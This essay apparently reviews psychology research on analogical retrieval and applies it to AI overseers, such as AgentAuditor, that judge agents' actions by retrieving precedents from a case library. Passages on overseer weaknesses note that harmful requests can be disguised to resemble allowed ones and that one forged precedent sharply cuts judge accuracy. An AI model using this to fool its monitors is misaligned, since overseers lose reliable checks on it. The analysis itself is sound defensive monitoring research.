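Similar objects added 44 percentage points to recall, whether or not the stories had the same causal structure. The same causal structure added three points, whether or not the objects were similar, and this difference was not statistically significant. Sharing a causal structure raised the soundness ratings by more than 1.5 points, while similar objects had no significant effect on them.

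In *Analogy and Similarity*, an earlier report of the experiment, Rattermann and Gentner (1987) describe soundness ratings by the students who had done the memory task. These ratings followed the same pattern. People were often reminded of stories that they themselves considered a poor basis for conclusions, and failed to recall ones they would have considered a good basis.

The two experiments gave different results on how much structure contributes to retrieval. Analogies led to more recall than first-order matches in Experiment 1 (44% against 25%) but hardly any more in Experiment 2 (12% against 9%). Gentner and colleagues call the evidence mixed and conclude that shared causal structure can sometimes help people retrieve a story, but less reliably than shared objects do.

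### Objects, events and forgotten plots

Kristian Hammond, a researcher in case-based reasoning, offered another possible explanation for the success of surface matches. He suggested that readers might fill in the causal structure themselves. A story about one country invading another calls to mind the usual reasons for wars, and those reasons, rather than the countries, may remind people of an earlier war story.

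Experiment 3 tested this with stories that shared objects with the originals and almost nothing else. In one original, the small country of Bolon conquers its neighbor Salam and offers it to warlike Mayonia in return for independence, but Mayonia overruns both. The objects-only match also has two weak countries and a strong neighbor, but they compete for tourists until a hurricane bankrupts all three.

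Students recalled 17% of the originals when given these objects-only matches, against 7% when given analogies. A story that shared only three countries with the original was a better reminder than one with the same plot but different characters. This counts against Hammond's explanation, since a hurricane and some tourists would hardly suggest the causes of a war. But students recalled 52% of the originals when given ordinary surface matches, which share events as well as objects. Shared events without shared objects had led to only 9% recall in Experiment 2. Memory therefore seems to respond best to similar things involved in similar events. In the deleted folder example, precedent S offers this combination, because in both cases an agent deletes a cache folder to free disk space.

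Hammond and two colleagues raised a different worry in 1991. They gave people scrambled versions of the later stories and found a similar pattern of recall, although people recalled less overall. Readers may never have taken in the plots of the originals, or may have forgotten them within the week, which would have left them only surface details to match.

In Experiment 4, Gentner and colleagues therefore tested whether readers still remembered the plots. Twenty-seven students read the original stories and came back a week later for a test that required no recall. For each original, 14 of them saw its literally similar match and its surface match, and chose the one that matched the original better. Both matches had objects and events similar to the original's, so only the causal structure could guide the choice. These students picked the literally similar story 82% of the time, so they must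 have remembered much of the causal structure.

The other 13 students chose between the analogy and the first-order match. They picked the analogy 55% of the time, about what guessing would produce. They had read the same originals under the same conditions, so they presumably remembered the plots just as well, but they could not recall them without familiar characters or objects in the new stories. This is good evidence that the students had not simply forgotten the plots, though they may not have understood them as thoroughly as they could have.

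### More than one kind of similarity

Gentner and colleagues found that people rated analogies as more similar to the originals than surface matches were, but recalled the analogies less than a quarter as often. This is strong evidence against treating similarity as a single quantity, an assumption the researchers find in many psychological models of memory. On that assumption, the more similar two cases are, the more easily one brings the other to mind and the more safely a person can reason from one to the other.

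The correlations in Experiment 2 support the same conclusion. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relationship. Across the 80 pairs of stories, rated similarity had a correlation of 0.69 with soundness, but only 0.17 with recall. The correlation between soundness and recall was 0.008. Neither correlation with recall was statistically significant. The authors describe a split between "the matches people get from memory and the matches they want".

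The results also conflict with the view, once common in case-based reasoning, that people store experiences under abstract headings such as shared goals and causes. If they did, analogies should have been about as easy to recall as literally similar stories. The paper proposes a computer model called MAC/FAC, which first runs a search that takes little computation and then compares structure.

Gentner and colleagues suggest that remembering by surface may still be sensible for people. In what they call a kind world, surface and structure usually go together, so something that looks like a tiger probably is one. Human memory is also enormous, and searching it by structure might return far too many cases. These suggestions are speculative, but they would explain why people manage well enough with a memory that does so badly on stories written to separate surface from structure.

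### Do people always judge by structure?

Some evidence also goes against the claim that people judge comparisons by structure. In a 1987 study that Gentner and colleagues discuss, Stephen Reed asked people to rate how useful one mathematical problem would be for solving another. Surface similarity strongly influenced the ratings. In some cases, people rated a problem that looked similar but needed a different method as more useful than one that looked different but had the right structure.

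Gentner and colleagues reply that usefulness and soundness may differ. Someone who knows little about a subject may find a problem with familiar objects easier to work with, even if a better match exists. People may also have lacked the mathematical knowledge to recognize the sound analogy. Gentner and colleagues cite evidence that expert mathematicians are better than novices at discarding unsuitable cases.

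The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. Seeing why two algebra problems need the same equation takes some training, unlike seeing why a hawk gives away her feathers. Later studies of algebra had mixed results. In *Selecting analogous problems* (1990), Reed, Ackinclose and Voss offered students two solved problems to help with a new one, one less inclusive than the new problem and one more inclusive. Students did significantly better with the solution to the more inclusive problem, but they chose between the two by how similar each seemed to the new one. But *Enhancing Students' Comprehension of the Conceptual Structure of Algebra Word Problems* (1992) reports that untrained students rated problems with the same conceptual structure as more helpful, and that brief instruction strengthened the effect.

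So people seem able to judge by structure when they understand what they are comparing, and to fall back on appearances when they don't. Many of the cases an overseer handles are more like algebra problems than fables, because they take technical knowledge to understand. For example, whether deleting a folder was reckless may depend on how a particular program rebuilds its cache.

### If an overseer retrieves cases as people do

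None of these experiments involved an embedding model, so their results apply to an overseer only if its search behaves like human memory. If it does, precedent S in the example would be much easier to find than precedent R. A judge model might well rate R as the better guide, just as the students rated analogies highly, but the search would never give it R, so improving the judge model would not solve the problem.

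A designer who found a sound precedent in a case library for every kind of mistake could still overestimate the library, because the overseer might not retrieve the right one. The students in Gick and Holyoak's experiment had the right story in memory but mostly didn't use it. To learn whether the overseer can find the right precedents, the designer would have to give it new cases and see what the search returns. Asking people to rate how similar the new cases are to the stored ones would be a poor substitute, because in Experiment 2 such ratings had little relation to recall.

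Literal similarity was the only type of match that people both recalled well and considered sound. This suggests that, for common situations, a designer could stock the library with pairs of cases that look alike but have opposite verdicts, such as the two deleted cache folders. A search by surface would tend to return both, and the judge model could compare them. This would help little in unfamiliar situations, where the only sound precedent may look completely different.

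An overseer is also less likely than most people to be in a kind world, because someone who wants a harmful request approved has a reason to make it look like requests the overseer usually allows. This would work better the more the overseer's memory search relies on surface similarity.

Even if the general pattern carried over to AI overseers, the percentages would not. In the experiments by Gentner and colleagues, each new story had only one match among those the students had read, so surface matches and analogies never competed with each other. In a real library they would, and an overseer that kept only its nearest few precedents could end up with nothing but surface matches. The students also often remembered nothing. In Experiment 2, surface matches failed to remind them of the original story almost half the time. A search that always returns its nearest precedents would supply a misleading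 case in situations where a person would have remembered none and had to think the matter through.

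## The view that retrieval depends on how cases were understood when stored

The students who read about Karla the hawk had no particular reason to care about her, and some psychologists think results like theirs come from shallow reading more than from any fixed property of memory. These psychologists think people can retrieve a case by its structure if they understood that structure when they stored the case, but that most laboratory tasks give people little reason to understand it.

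### Dunbar's paradox

In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar studied creative scientists working on significant problems. Much of the material came from the weekly meetings of biology laboratories. *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, by Dunbar and Blanchette, reports that the scientists often used analogies based on structure, and that the kind of analogy changed with their goals. Studies of political debate found much the same. In both settings, more than half of the analogies had no apparent surface similarity to the subject under discussion.

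People use structural analogies easily at work but rarely in the laboratory, which Dunbar called the analogical paradox. Dunbar's explanation is that someone who passively reads a story stores it superficially, while someone pursuing a goal that matters to them attends to how things work.

However, a researcher observing a meeting hears only the analogies that scientists come up with, not the useful cases they know but fail to recall. The fortress experiments counted those failures.

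### Asking people for their own analogies

Blanchette and Dunbar (1998), in *Constraints on the production and evaluation of analogies*, studied the question experimentally. They asked participants to imagine they were consultants to a campaign about whether the government should eliminate its budget deficit, and gave them 20 minutes to think of analogies for one side or the other. They counted an analogy as high in surface similarity if it mentioned money or budgets or came from politics or economics.

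Participants produced 262 analogies for the deficit. Most shared a systematic structure with it, and 191 (73%) had low surface similarity to it. The other 71 used sources such as family budgets, debts and mortgages. In a later experiment, the researchers supplied the sources in advance, and people then retrieved them mainly by surface similarity. The task therefore seems to strongly affect which kind of similarity guides retrieval.

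Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino, psychologists at the University of Comahue in Argentina, doubted that the first task measured retrieval. Someone who compares the deficit to a leaking boat may have made up the boat to suit the argument rather than remembered one. People also know far more about other subjects than about politics and economics, so many of their analogies would be distant even if surface similarity helped retrieval.

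Their own study, which Gentner describes, used popular films that participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants read about a new situation with the same structure as an episode in one of the films and had to find a persuasive analogy for it. The episode was retrieved and used by 70% of participants when the situation also looked like the film, and by 30% when it did not. This is a good reply, because nobody had to memorize anything for the experiment and the researchers knew what was in participants' memory. Structure still had some influence, since nearly a third of participants retrieved the film without surface similarity.

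### The pizza trucks

Others have questioned the Karla stories themselves. Karla gives a man feathers and receives a promise of safety. The eagle in the surface match does the same, and only the endings of the two stories clearly differ, so a person reminded of Karla by the eagle might be responding partly to structure.

Raynal, Clément and Sander (2020), in *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?*, wrote new stories to remove this overlap. Each new story resembled one earlier story only on the surface and another only in structure. Trench, Tavernini and colleagues (2020), in *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches*, describe one set. In the new story, a pizza seller gives generous advice to a rival parked nearby, and the grateful rival moves away. The analogous earlier story is about two girls who like the same boy. The surface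 match is about two pizza sellers in Italian costume who later put on German costume and sell sausages. People recalled the analogies 80% of the time, nearly four times as often as the surface matches.

Trench and colleagues agreed that surface matches shouldn't share the plot, but thought these shared too little else. The sausage story includes pizza sellers but almost none of the same events. The researchers wrote two kinds of surface match, one with similar objects and similar actions in a different causal order, and one with similar objects only. In one of their new stories, stingy Andrea puts off calling a repairman about her oven door, fastens it with an ugly latch and never calls him. The analogous story is about a goalkeeper who mends her gloves with rubber bands instead of going to a seamstress. In the surface match with similar actions, thrifty Natalie pays an electrician, learns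 by watching him and later fixes her mixer.

Each row of the table gives the results for 30 students. They could name more than one story, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.

| What the surface match shared | The competing analogy | Surface matches recalled | Analogies recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and actions | Moderately distant | 96% | 53% |
| Objects only | Moderately distant | 59% | 76% |
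| Objects and actions | More distant | 97% | 28% |
| Objects only | More distant | 72% | 71% |

Students recalled stories with similar objects in similar events clearly more often than stories with similar structure. Neither difference in the objects-only rows was statistically significant, so similar objects alone had no clear advantage over structure. These students recalled many more analogies than the readers of the Karla stories had, perhaps because they had to write out every story from memory soon after reading it.

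### Birthday cake and unwanted gifts

Raynal, Clément and Sander (2024) reply in *The role of surface and structural similarities* that even Natalie's story shares some structure with Andrea's, because both women face a repair bill they would rather not pay. The objection is fair, but it may be impossible to satisfy. Actions have typical causes and results, so two stories with similar actions will nearly always share some structure.

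Their own experiment used video clips of about 30 seconds. In one, a birthday guest finds a hair on her slice of cake and gives it to someone else so that she can take the last clean slice. Participants had already seen six clips, including a structural match, in which a student passes off a wobbly chair in the same way, and a surface match, in which a couple blows out candles on a cake. Of the 113 people who recalled exactly one clip, 72% recalled the structural match and 19% the surface match. With nine earlier clips, the figures were 82% and 10%. When the researchers removed the trick from the chair clip, 88% of those who recalled a single clip recalled the couple, which shows that the cake was a strong enough cue.

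These differences are large, but people had only nine clips to search their memory for. The instructions also told anyone who remembered several clips to report only the best match. Some people may have remembered both a surface match and a structural match, then chosen the structural one. The differences would then partly reflect how people compare cases, as well as how they find them.

In *Bridging the “retrieval gap”*, Raynal, Clément and colleagues (2026) avoided the small library by using people's own memories. Students read short anecdotes and reported any memories that came to mind. When an anecdote combined a familiar plot with its usual setting, such as pretending to like a sweater, 319 of the 502 memories matched both plot and setting, and 59 matched the plot alone. When the researchers then used less usual settings, such as pretending to like a pen for university, 211 of 311 memories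 matched the plot alone, and 16 matched the setting alone.

Students surely had plenty of memories of pens, so this is strong evidence that a familiar plot can guide retrieval. However, the scoring treated school supplies as the surface and the unwanted gift as structure. A memory of an ugly scarf from an aunt would count as having no surface similarity, although it also involves a gift and a giver. The first half of the study also shows that people still favor a case that matches in both surface and structure when they have one. Olguín, Tavernini and colleagues tested people who had reported living through a suitable event, and they take the more pessimistic side in *Retrieving a Distant Analog From Memory in Daily Life is Very Unlikely*.

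### What experts notice

The two camps disagree more about how common the problem is than about its cause. Both accept that people retrieve cases by structure more easily when they already have a category for that structure. In 1981, Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser reported that physics experts sort problems by the principle needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy, while novices sort them by objects, such as springs or slopes. An expert has in effect stored two slope problems separately if they need different principles, even though a novice would group them together.

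Sorting problems laid out on a table is different from recalling them, but Gentner cites other studies in which people became better at retrieving purely structural matches as they gained expertise. Raynal and Sander's review of about a hundred studies, summarized in Neuroscience News' *Memory Chooses Meaning Over Surface Similarities*, extends this to everyday life. They conclude that retrieval depends mainly on how people encoded a situation (how they represented it to themselves), which depends on the categories they had available. Almost everyone has a category for excuses, for example, and is in that sense an expert on them.

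This would explain the result of another film study by Minervino and Trench. People read a story about scientists trying to reproduce earthquakes while a firefighter kept watch from a helicopter. The story reminded them of *San Andreas*, in which a firefighter flies a helicopter during an earthquake, more often than of *Jurassic Park*, in which people recreate dinosaurs. Few people have a ready-made category for reproducing dangerous natural phenomena.

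### Comparing two cases

If people lack the right category, they can sometimes build it by comparing examples. In *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) tested whether this would help people recall cases already in their memory. The participants were 124 management consultants with an average of about 15 years of work experience. They read about two negotiations that ended in a contingent contract, an agreement whose terms depend on the outcome of a future event. Half compared the two cases, and half described each separately. All then tried to recall an example of the same principle, preferably from their own experience.

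Of those who had compared the cases, 63% recalled an analogy, compared with 42% of the others. They also did better in a practice negotiation afterwards, where 59% of their pairs agreed on a contingent contract, compared with 33% of the other pairs. In a later experiment with business students, people who studied two cases separately recalled no better examples than people who read only one.

The consultants might have invented their examples, so another experiment controlled which cases participants had in memory. Seventy-three undergraduates read seven negotiations, one of which involved a contingent contract and two of which merely looked like the cases they would see later. Half an hour afterwards, they read the two new cases and tried to recall the best match.

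| | Compared the two cases | Studied them separately |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled the contingent contract | 27% | 6% |
| Recalled a surface match | 30% | 78% |

Students who studied the cases separately had two chances to recall something, one after each case. This makes their 6% more striking, but it may also have raised their 78%. Even after comparing the cases, most students failed to recall the right case.

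The team also gave students the radiation problem and a firefighting problem with the same solution, about 25 minutes after the students had started on a set of cases that included the fortress story. Of those who compared the two problems, 31% solved the radiation problem, against 5% of those who took them one at a time. But the first group also had a hint that one strategy would solve both problems. Similar shares of the two groups (18% and 14%) reported thinking of the fortress story, so comparison may have helped students solve the problem without reminding them of that story.

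In all these experiments, people stored the old cases before they made the comparison. The comparison changed how they understood the new cases, so the results support only half of the view. For the other half, the team used a computer simulation of memory with more than 75 stored items. Each item has the same total weight, divided among everything in it, so a story full of hawks and arrows has less weight left for its causes than an abstract summary does. Given a specific story as the cue, the simulation retrieved stored summaries 57% of the time and stored analogies 14% of the time.

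### Giving the relation a name

Nineteen of the consultants recalled value billing, in which a firm charges a low basic fee and earns a bonus if its work succeeds. This is a contingent contract, but consultants don't call it one. They would probably have made the connection more easily if they had learned both under one name.

Jamrozik and Gentner (2020) study how language can help people retrieve cases by their relations. One of their examples is the positive feedback loop. In one case, melting ice raises temperatures, which melts more ice. In another, a microphone picks up sound from its own speaker, which makes the sound louder. People who read about the ice tended to recall an unrelated passage on environmental science, not the microphone. A shared label gives the two cases something in common that doesn't depend on ice or microphones, provided people use the same label each time. Raynal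 and colleagues count this work as evidence that a common category helps people retrieve cases that look different. They also describe a study by Snoddy and Kurtz, who taught people a new category, "problem-as-a-solution", with summaries, a label and practice. This training was particularly effective at helping people retrieve structural matches.

A category can still be too broad to pick out a single case. *Retrieval of Analogous Events Belonging to the Same Schema-Governed Category* reports that people preferred earlier events from the same category as the new event, and among those, preferred the ones closer to it on the dimensions that matter for that category.

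### What to write down in a case library

To store a case well, an overseer would record why it got its verdict, in terms that also fit cases from other settings. In the deleted folder example, precedent S, where the agent checked first, scored higher by word counts (0.64) than precedent R, the deleted contacts (0.48). The designer could shorten R to its reason: "The agent deleted something without checking that a copy existed." R's score would then rise to 0.55, because the mailing list would no longer dilute it, but it would still be below S's.

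The order reverses only when the new case is described in the same way. Its description is then identical to R's, so R scores 1. S becomes "The agent deleted something after confirming that it could be rebuilt" and scores 0.37. This calculation is idealized because it assumes consistent wording and that whoever describes the new case already knows that checking is what matters. If R's entry were "erased files with no backup", a word count would find no match, though an embedding model would probably do better.

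Writing down reasons helps retrieval only if the search uses them. AgentAuditor, for instance, uses its tags only to reorder the results of a full-text search, so a precedent like R could be left out before its tags had any effect.

Short descriptions also leave out facts. The sentence about R omits what the user had asked for, and the verdict in a later case might depend on whether the user had said the files were disposable. A designer could reduce this risk by searching on the description and giving the judge model the full record.

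Improving the search might achieve as much as improving the descriptions if the important facts are in the record, but often they may not be. If a log lists the command that deleted the folder but not whether the agent checked the folder first, S and the new case will have identical records even though they call for opposite verdicts, and no search method can tell them apart.

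## The view that retrieval needs a second step that compares structure

Rewriting a case library takes a lot of work, and whoever does it has to guess which facts will matter in cases that haven't happened yet. Another proposal keeps the crude search and adds a step after it. The overseer quickly fetches a batch of candidates, then carefully compares each one with the new case and keeps those whose structure matches.

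Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) developed this idea into a model of human memory in *MAC/FAC*, short for "many are called but few are chosen". They wanted to explain the results of the Karla the hawk experiments, including why a purely structural analogy occasionally comes to mind. The model has two steps because careful comparison is slow. On their computer, the quick comparison took about 0.002 seconds for a pair of stories and the careful one about four seconds, so carefully comparing a new story with 1,000 stored ones would take over an hour.

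### Counting predicates

Someone has to translate each case from plain text into the notation of structure-mapping theory before MAC/FAC can use it. In this notation, a statement looks like COLLIDE(x, y), where COLLIDE is the predicate. The MAC step reduces each case to a content vector, which lists how many times each predicate occurs. The vector leaves out who did what to whom, so "Helen attracted Jeff" and "Jeff attracted Helen" have the same vector.

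The program scales every vector to length 1, then takes the dot product of the new case's vector with each stored vector, which equals their cosine similarity.

The score roughly predicts how well the cases will match in the careful comparison. If a predicate occurs in both cases, the statements containing it might correspond, and the dot product in effect counts these possible pairs. It usually counts too many, because some pairs turn out not to fit together. MAC sends the highest-scoring case, and any others within 10% of its score, to the careful comparison.

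### Lining up two cases

The FAC step runs the structure-mapping engine, a program that Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner built in the 1980s to simulate structure-mapping theory. It compares two cases in four stages:

1. It pairs statements that have the same predicate, and then pairs the things those statements connect. If each case contains a CAUSE statement, for example, it pairs the two causes and the two effects.
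2. It joins the pairs into larger mappings that obey one-to-one correspondence and parallel connectivity.
3. It scores each mapping. Every pair starts with some points and passes a share of its score down to the pairs beneath it, so objects that belong to a deep, connected structure score highly. The mapping's score is the total.
4. It carries over, as guesses, statements from the old case that have no counterpart in the new one.

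One of the paper's examples compares two scenes. In the first, a man called Grant repairs a robot. In the second, a man called Jack types at a robot's keyboard and the robot repairs a car. Grant could correspond to Jack, since both are people, or to Jack's robot, since both do the repairing, but no consistent mapping can include both pairs. The best mapping matches Grant with Jack's robot, and the robot that Grant repairs with the car. Content vectors can't determine which mapping is best in cases like this, because they don't record which object plays which role.

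### The deleted folder, in two steps

In the deleted folder example, precedent S shares the folder with the new case, and precedent R shares the missing check. The central statement in the new case could be WITHOUT[DELETE(agent, folder), CHECK(agent, folder)], meaning that the deletion happened and the check did not. These are invented content vectors for simplified versions of the three cases:

| Predicate | New case | S | R |
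|---|---|---|---|
| DELETE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CHECK | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| WITHOUT | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AFTER | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CACHE | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| FOLDER | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CONTACTS | 0 | 0 | 1 |

S shares four predicates with the new case and scores 4/√(5 × 5), or 0.80. R shares three and scores 3/√(5 × 4), or 0.67. S scores higher because two words describing the folder outweigh the one word for how the deletion and the check were related. Under the 10% rule, the cut-off is 0.72, so R is already excluded. If the designer widens the margin to 20%, the cut-off falls to 0.64 and both precedents pass.

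Suppose that in the FAC step every pair starts with one point and passes its full score down to each pair beneath it. For S, AFTER and WITHOUT don't match because they are different predicates. The engine can still pair DELETE, CHECK, CACHE and FOLDER with their counterparts, and each of these pairs gets one point. The pair of agents ends up with three points and the pair of folders with five, for a total of 12.

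For R, the WITHOUT statements do match. They score one point and raise DELETE and CHECK to two points each. The agents then reach five points, and so does the pairing of the folder with the contacts. R's total is 15, and S is now more than 10% behind, so only R reaches the judge model. If R's record also gave the unchecked deletion as the cause of its verdict, the engine would propose "unacceptable" for the new case.

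R's lead depends on the settings. If each pair passed down only half its score, S and R would tie at nine points, because the engine also gives credit for similar objects. Forbus and colleagues included this credit on purpose because they were modeling people, who often recall surface matches. A designer who wants sound precedents has no reason to include it. If the scores ignored descriptions of objects, R would beat S whatever share each pair passed down.

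### What the simulations reproduced

Forbus and colleagues tested the model on nine sets of the Karla the hawk stories, which they wrote out as statements. In the first simulation, the model's memory held the nine originals and nine first-order matches. The model found the right original for all nine literally similar stories, eight of the nine surface matches and six of the nine analogies.

The researchers then reversed the task. They searched with each original in turn, and the memory held either all four variants of that original or all but the literally similar one. The table gives the total number of stories that passed each step over the nine searches.

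| Stored story | All variants: after MAC | All variants: after FAC | No literal matches: after MAC | No literal matches: after FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | 7 | 7 | – | – |
| Surface match | 7 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Analogy | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| First-order match only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| From another set | 12 | 2 | 10 | 1 |

In every simulation, the types of match had the same order as in the human experiments: literal similarity, surface match, analogy, first-order match. The researchers tried to reproduce only the order, not the percentages.

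The last two columns are rather discouraging for a designer, though, because the program returned more surface matches than analogies even after a structural comparison. FAC normally scores an analogy higher than a surface match, but MAC often didn't pass it both. MAC passed FAC only five of the nine analogies, and FAC accepted all five.

Widening the first step changes this. The researchers reran the simulations with margins from 1% to 100% for each step. With a MAC margin of 10% or 20%, the program behaved like people for nearly every FAC margin. When they set MAC to 30% or more and kept FAC at 10% or 20%, the program returned analogies at least as often as surface matches. They counted this as a failure because people don't remember that way, but it is what an overseer needs. A wider MAC margin also requires many more slow comparisons. Widening the FAC margin as well eventually let in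 unrelated stories.

They also tried leaving some information out of the content vectors. Vectors that counted only object descriptions never reproduced the human pattern. Counting only relations reproduced it at some settings, but then about half of the memory went through to FAC. Relations such as CAUSE occur in almost every story, so they don't narrow a search much by themselves.

A further test compared MAC/FAC with a rival model, ARCS, on a library of 100 of Aesop's fables. Given a story analogous to the fable of the sour grapes, both programs found the fable. After the researchers added 25 Shakespeare plays to the library, MAC/FAC still found it, but ARCS put *The Taming of the Shrew* first. This is mildly encouraging for using MAC/FAC with growing libraries, although 125 stories is a small collection.

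The biggest obstacle to using MAC/FAC in an overseer is its notation. The engine pairs relations only if their predicates are identical, so "bestow" and "bequeath" don't match unless someone breaks both down into "give". The researchers could keep their predicates consistent across a few dozen stories, but an overseer would need something to translate thousands of untidy logs just as consistently, and a mistake in translation could make the engine miss the relation that matters.

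### Choosing a case whose solution can be reused

A good structural match isn't much help if the old solution won't work in the new situation. In *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design*, Smyth and Keane (1994) describe Déjà Vu, a program they built to write control software for vehicles that carry steel around a mill. Déjà Vu estimates how much adaptation each past case would need before it picks one, whereas most case-based programs pick the most similar case on the assumption that it will be easy to adapt.

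To do this, it uses "adaptation specialists", each of which can make one kind of change, such as turning a one-speed journey into a two-speed journey. During retrieval, the program first discards cases that none of its specialists could adapt to the new problem. It then matches the remaining cases to the problem feature by feature, accepting a match only if a specialist can handle the difference, and drops any case that leaves part of the problem uncovered. Finally, it checks for side effects. For example, a faster journey uses more power, so the vehicle might run out on the way. The program chooses the case that needs the least adaptation overall.

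Smyth and Keane tested Déjà Vu on 45 problems, after working out which stored case would be easiest to adapt to each one. With 45 cases from a single plant layout in the library, Déjà Vu found the easiest case every time, and a standard similarity measure found it 70% of the time. With 120 cases from eight layouts, Déjà Vu still scored 100%, but the standard measure fell to 12%. The standard measure kept ranking cases from the same plant as the new problem highest because they mentioned exactly the same vehicles and places, even though a case from another plant was often easier to adapt.

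Déjà Vu selects cases by the same quality that the test measures, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The drop to 12% is more informative. Similarity became a much worse guide when the library was more varied, even though the added variety should have made the library more useful. The same could happen to an overseer whose library combines records from many companies or products. The pair developed the argument in *Adaptation-Guided Retrieval* (1998), subtitled "Questioning the Similarity Assumption in Reasoning".

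The solution an overseer reuses is a verdict. R's verdict can still apply after the change from contacts to a folder, but S's can't after the change from checking to not checking. To select precedents this way, the overseer would need to know which differences are harmless, just as Déjà Vu needs its specialists. It might learn some of this from experience. Leake and colleagues (1997), in *Case-Based Similarity Assessment*, tied similarity judgments to a library of a planning program's past adaptations and found that this improved case selection.

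### AgentAuditor's version

AgentAuditor, Luo and colleagues' overseer for agents' actions, also has two steps, but it uses embeddings instead of predicates. The standard version shortlists eight precedents by their full text, reranks them by their labels for scenario, risk and behavior, and gives the judge model the top three with their worked reasoning.

The system made the models of the time more accurate, though the gains varied. On R-Judge, a benchmark of several hundred agent records labelled safe or unsafe, it raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from 81.2% to 96.1%. A single human annotator averaged 95.7%. The small model Qwen-2.5-7B rose only from 70.0% to 75.3% on the same benchmark. On the team's own set of security cases, Gemini's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 93.2%.

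Precedents also helped the judge model apply the intended standard. The team labelled its borderline safety cases twice, once strictly and once leniently. Without precedents, Gemini's judgments matched 68.0% of the strict labels and 82.6% of the lenient ones. With precedents labelled by the same standard, they matched about 91% in each set.

Luo and colleagues removed or changed parts of the system one at a time to see which ones mattered. All the results below are for Gemini on R-Judge.

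| What the judge model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All the stored cases, with reasoning | 72.0% |
| No precedents | 81.2% |
| Three random cases, with reasoning | 82.8% |
| The top three cases, without reasoning | 83.3% |
| The cases ranked fourth to sixth, with reasoning | 91.3% |
| The top three cases, chosen without using labels | 94.1% |
| The top three cases, full system | 96.1% |

Choosing similar cases matters, since random ones barely helped and the judge model did worse with every case than with none. But most of the gain remained without the labels, which added only two percentage points, or about 11 records.

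Even those two points may not come from reranking. AgentAuditor also uses the labels to group past records and decide which ones to store, so removing them changes the library as well as the ranking. The choice of stored cases can matter a great deal, since replacing the grouping method with any of three common alternatives lowered accuracy to between 84.1% and 87.0%. A cleaner test would keep the library fixed and turn off only the reranking.

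The accuracy figures also don't show how well the system handles misleading precedents, because they are averages over whole benchmarks. Testing that would require pairs like S and R, in which the precedent that looks closer has the wrong verdict. In one experiment, the team replaced one of the three chosen cases with a forged one with misleading reasoning. Accuracy fell to 82.7%, so one bad case can cancel most of the benefit of the other two.

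Some of the benefit doesn't seem to require close precedents. With a library built from R-Judge, Gemini scored 85.1% on the security cases, compared with 72.3% without precedents and 93.2% with a library from the security set itself. Luo and colleagues think the worked reasoning provides a pattern that also applies to other kinds of case.

### Labels are not mappings

The labels are very short. The instructions allow one to three words each for the scenario and the type of risk, and fewer than ten words for the behavior. In the deleted folder example, they might look like this:

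| | New case | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | File management | File management | Contact management |
| Risk | Data loss | None applicable | Data loss |
| Behavior | Deleted folder without checking | Deleted folder after checking | Deleted contacts without checking |

The scenario label matches S better, and the risk label matches R better. The behavior label could match either, because the new case shares "deleted folder" with S and "without checking" with R. The ranking would then depend on how the embedding model treats these phrases and how much weight the designer gives each label. Unlike the structure-mapping engine, the system never pairs the folder with the contacts or confirms that the agent's failure to check plays the same part in both cases.

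Labels do have practical advantages. A language model can write them for ordinary logs, and embeddings can match phrases that use different words. Labels can also capture structure when the person or model writing them has noticed it.

But by that point the language model has already made much of the judgment through its labelling. Its instructions are to write "None Applicable" if there is no specific risk, and to describe either why the behavior was unsafe or how it stayed safe. If the model misses the danger in the new case, it will probably label the case harmless. The reranking will then favor harmless precedents such as S, which would make the original mistake look well supported.

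### When the first search misses the right case

The second step can only choose from the precedents on the shortlist. In the simulation with all four variants in memory, MAC left six of the nine analogies off the shortlist, and FAC rejected one of the three it received. A better second step could therefore have recovered only one of the seven lost analogies.

People seem to have the same problem. Forbus and colleagues describe an experiment by Schumacher and Gentner in which people read a list of proverbs and later saw new ones that resembled them in either surface or structure. Some participants wrote down any earlier proverb that came to mind, and recalled about twice as many surface matches as structural ones. Others were told to report only structural matches, and as many as possible. They reported far fewer surface matches but no more structural ones. Similarly, telling a judge model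 to ignore superficial resemblance might help it reject S, but wouldn't help it find R.

AgentAuditor's R-Judge results provide little evidence about this limit, because that library holds only 24 cases. A shortlist of eight is a third of the library, so the first search doesn't have to be very good. In a library of 10,000 cases, the same shortlist would be less than a thousandth, and a precedent like R could easily rank too low to be included. A designer can make the shortlist longer, but then the overseer has to make more of the slow comparisons.

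Forbus and colleagues conjecture that it could also help to search more than once, changing the description of the new case in response to each partial match. This would suit the deleted folder well. The first search might return only S. Comparing S with the new case would show that the important difference is the missing check, and a second search for deletions without a check could then find R.

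## The view that the relevant features must be fixed in advance

Precedent S differs from the new case in one obvious way, but most pairs of cases differ in dozens of ways, and matching their structures doesn't settle which differences should change the verdict. Some legal theorists conclude that resemblance can't support a verdict until something, usually a rule, determines which resemblances count. If they are right, an overseer's designer should decide which features matter before building the search for past cases.

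### Why resemblance might not be a reason

Whether a knife is more like a gun or a teaspoon depends on the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the gun is the better match if the issue is weapons, and the teaspoon if it is cutlery.

The law professor Larry Alexander, in *Bad Beginnings* (1996), argues that everything is like and unlike everything else in countless ways. Suppose one person drives a Toyota at 65 miles per hour, another an Acura at 65, and a third a Honda at 50. If the speed limit is 55, the first two drivers are legally alike and the third is different. But anyone who knows the limit can apply it to each driver separately, so comparing the drivers adds nothing.

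Alexander accepts two ways of justifying a legal decision. A judge can reason morally about the case, treating past verdicts as evidence that may be wrong. Or the judge can apply a rule laid down by someone with authority, such as an earlier court. Alexander rejects a third method, in which the judge ignores earlier courts' reasons, treats their verdicts as fixed, and looks for a principle that would justify them all.

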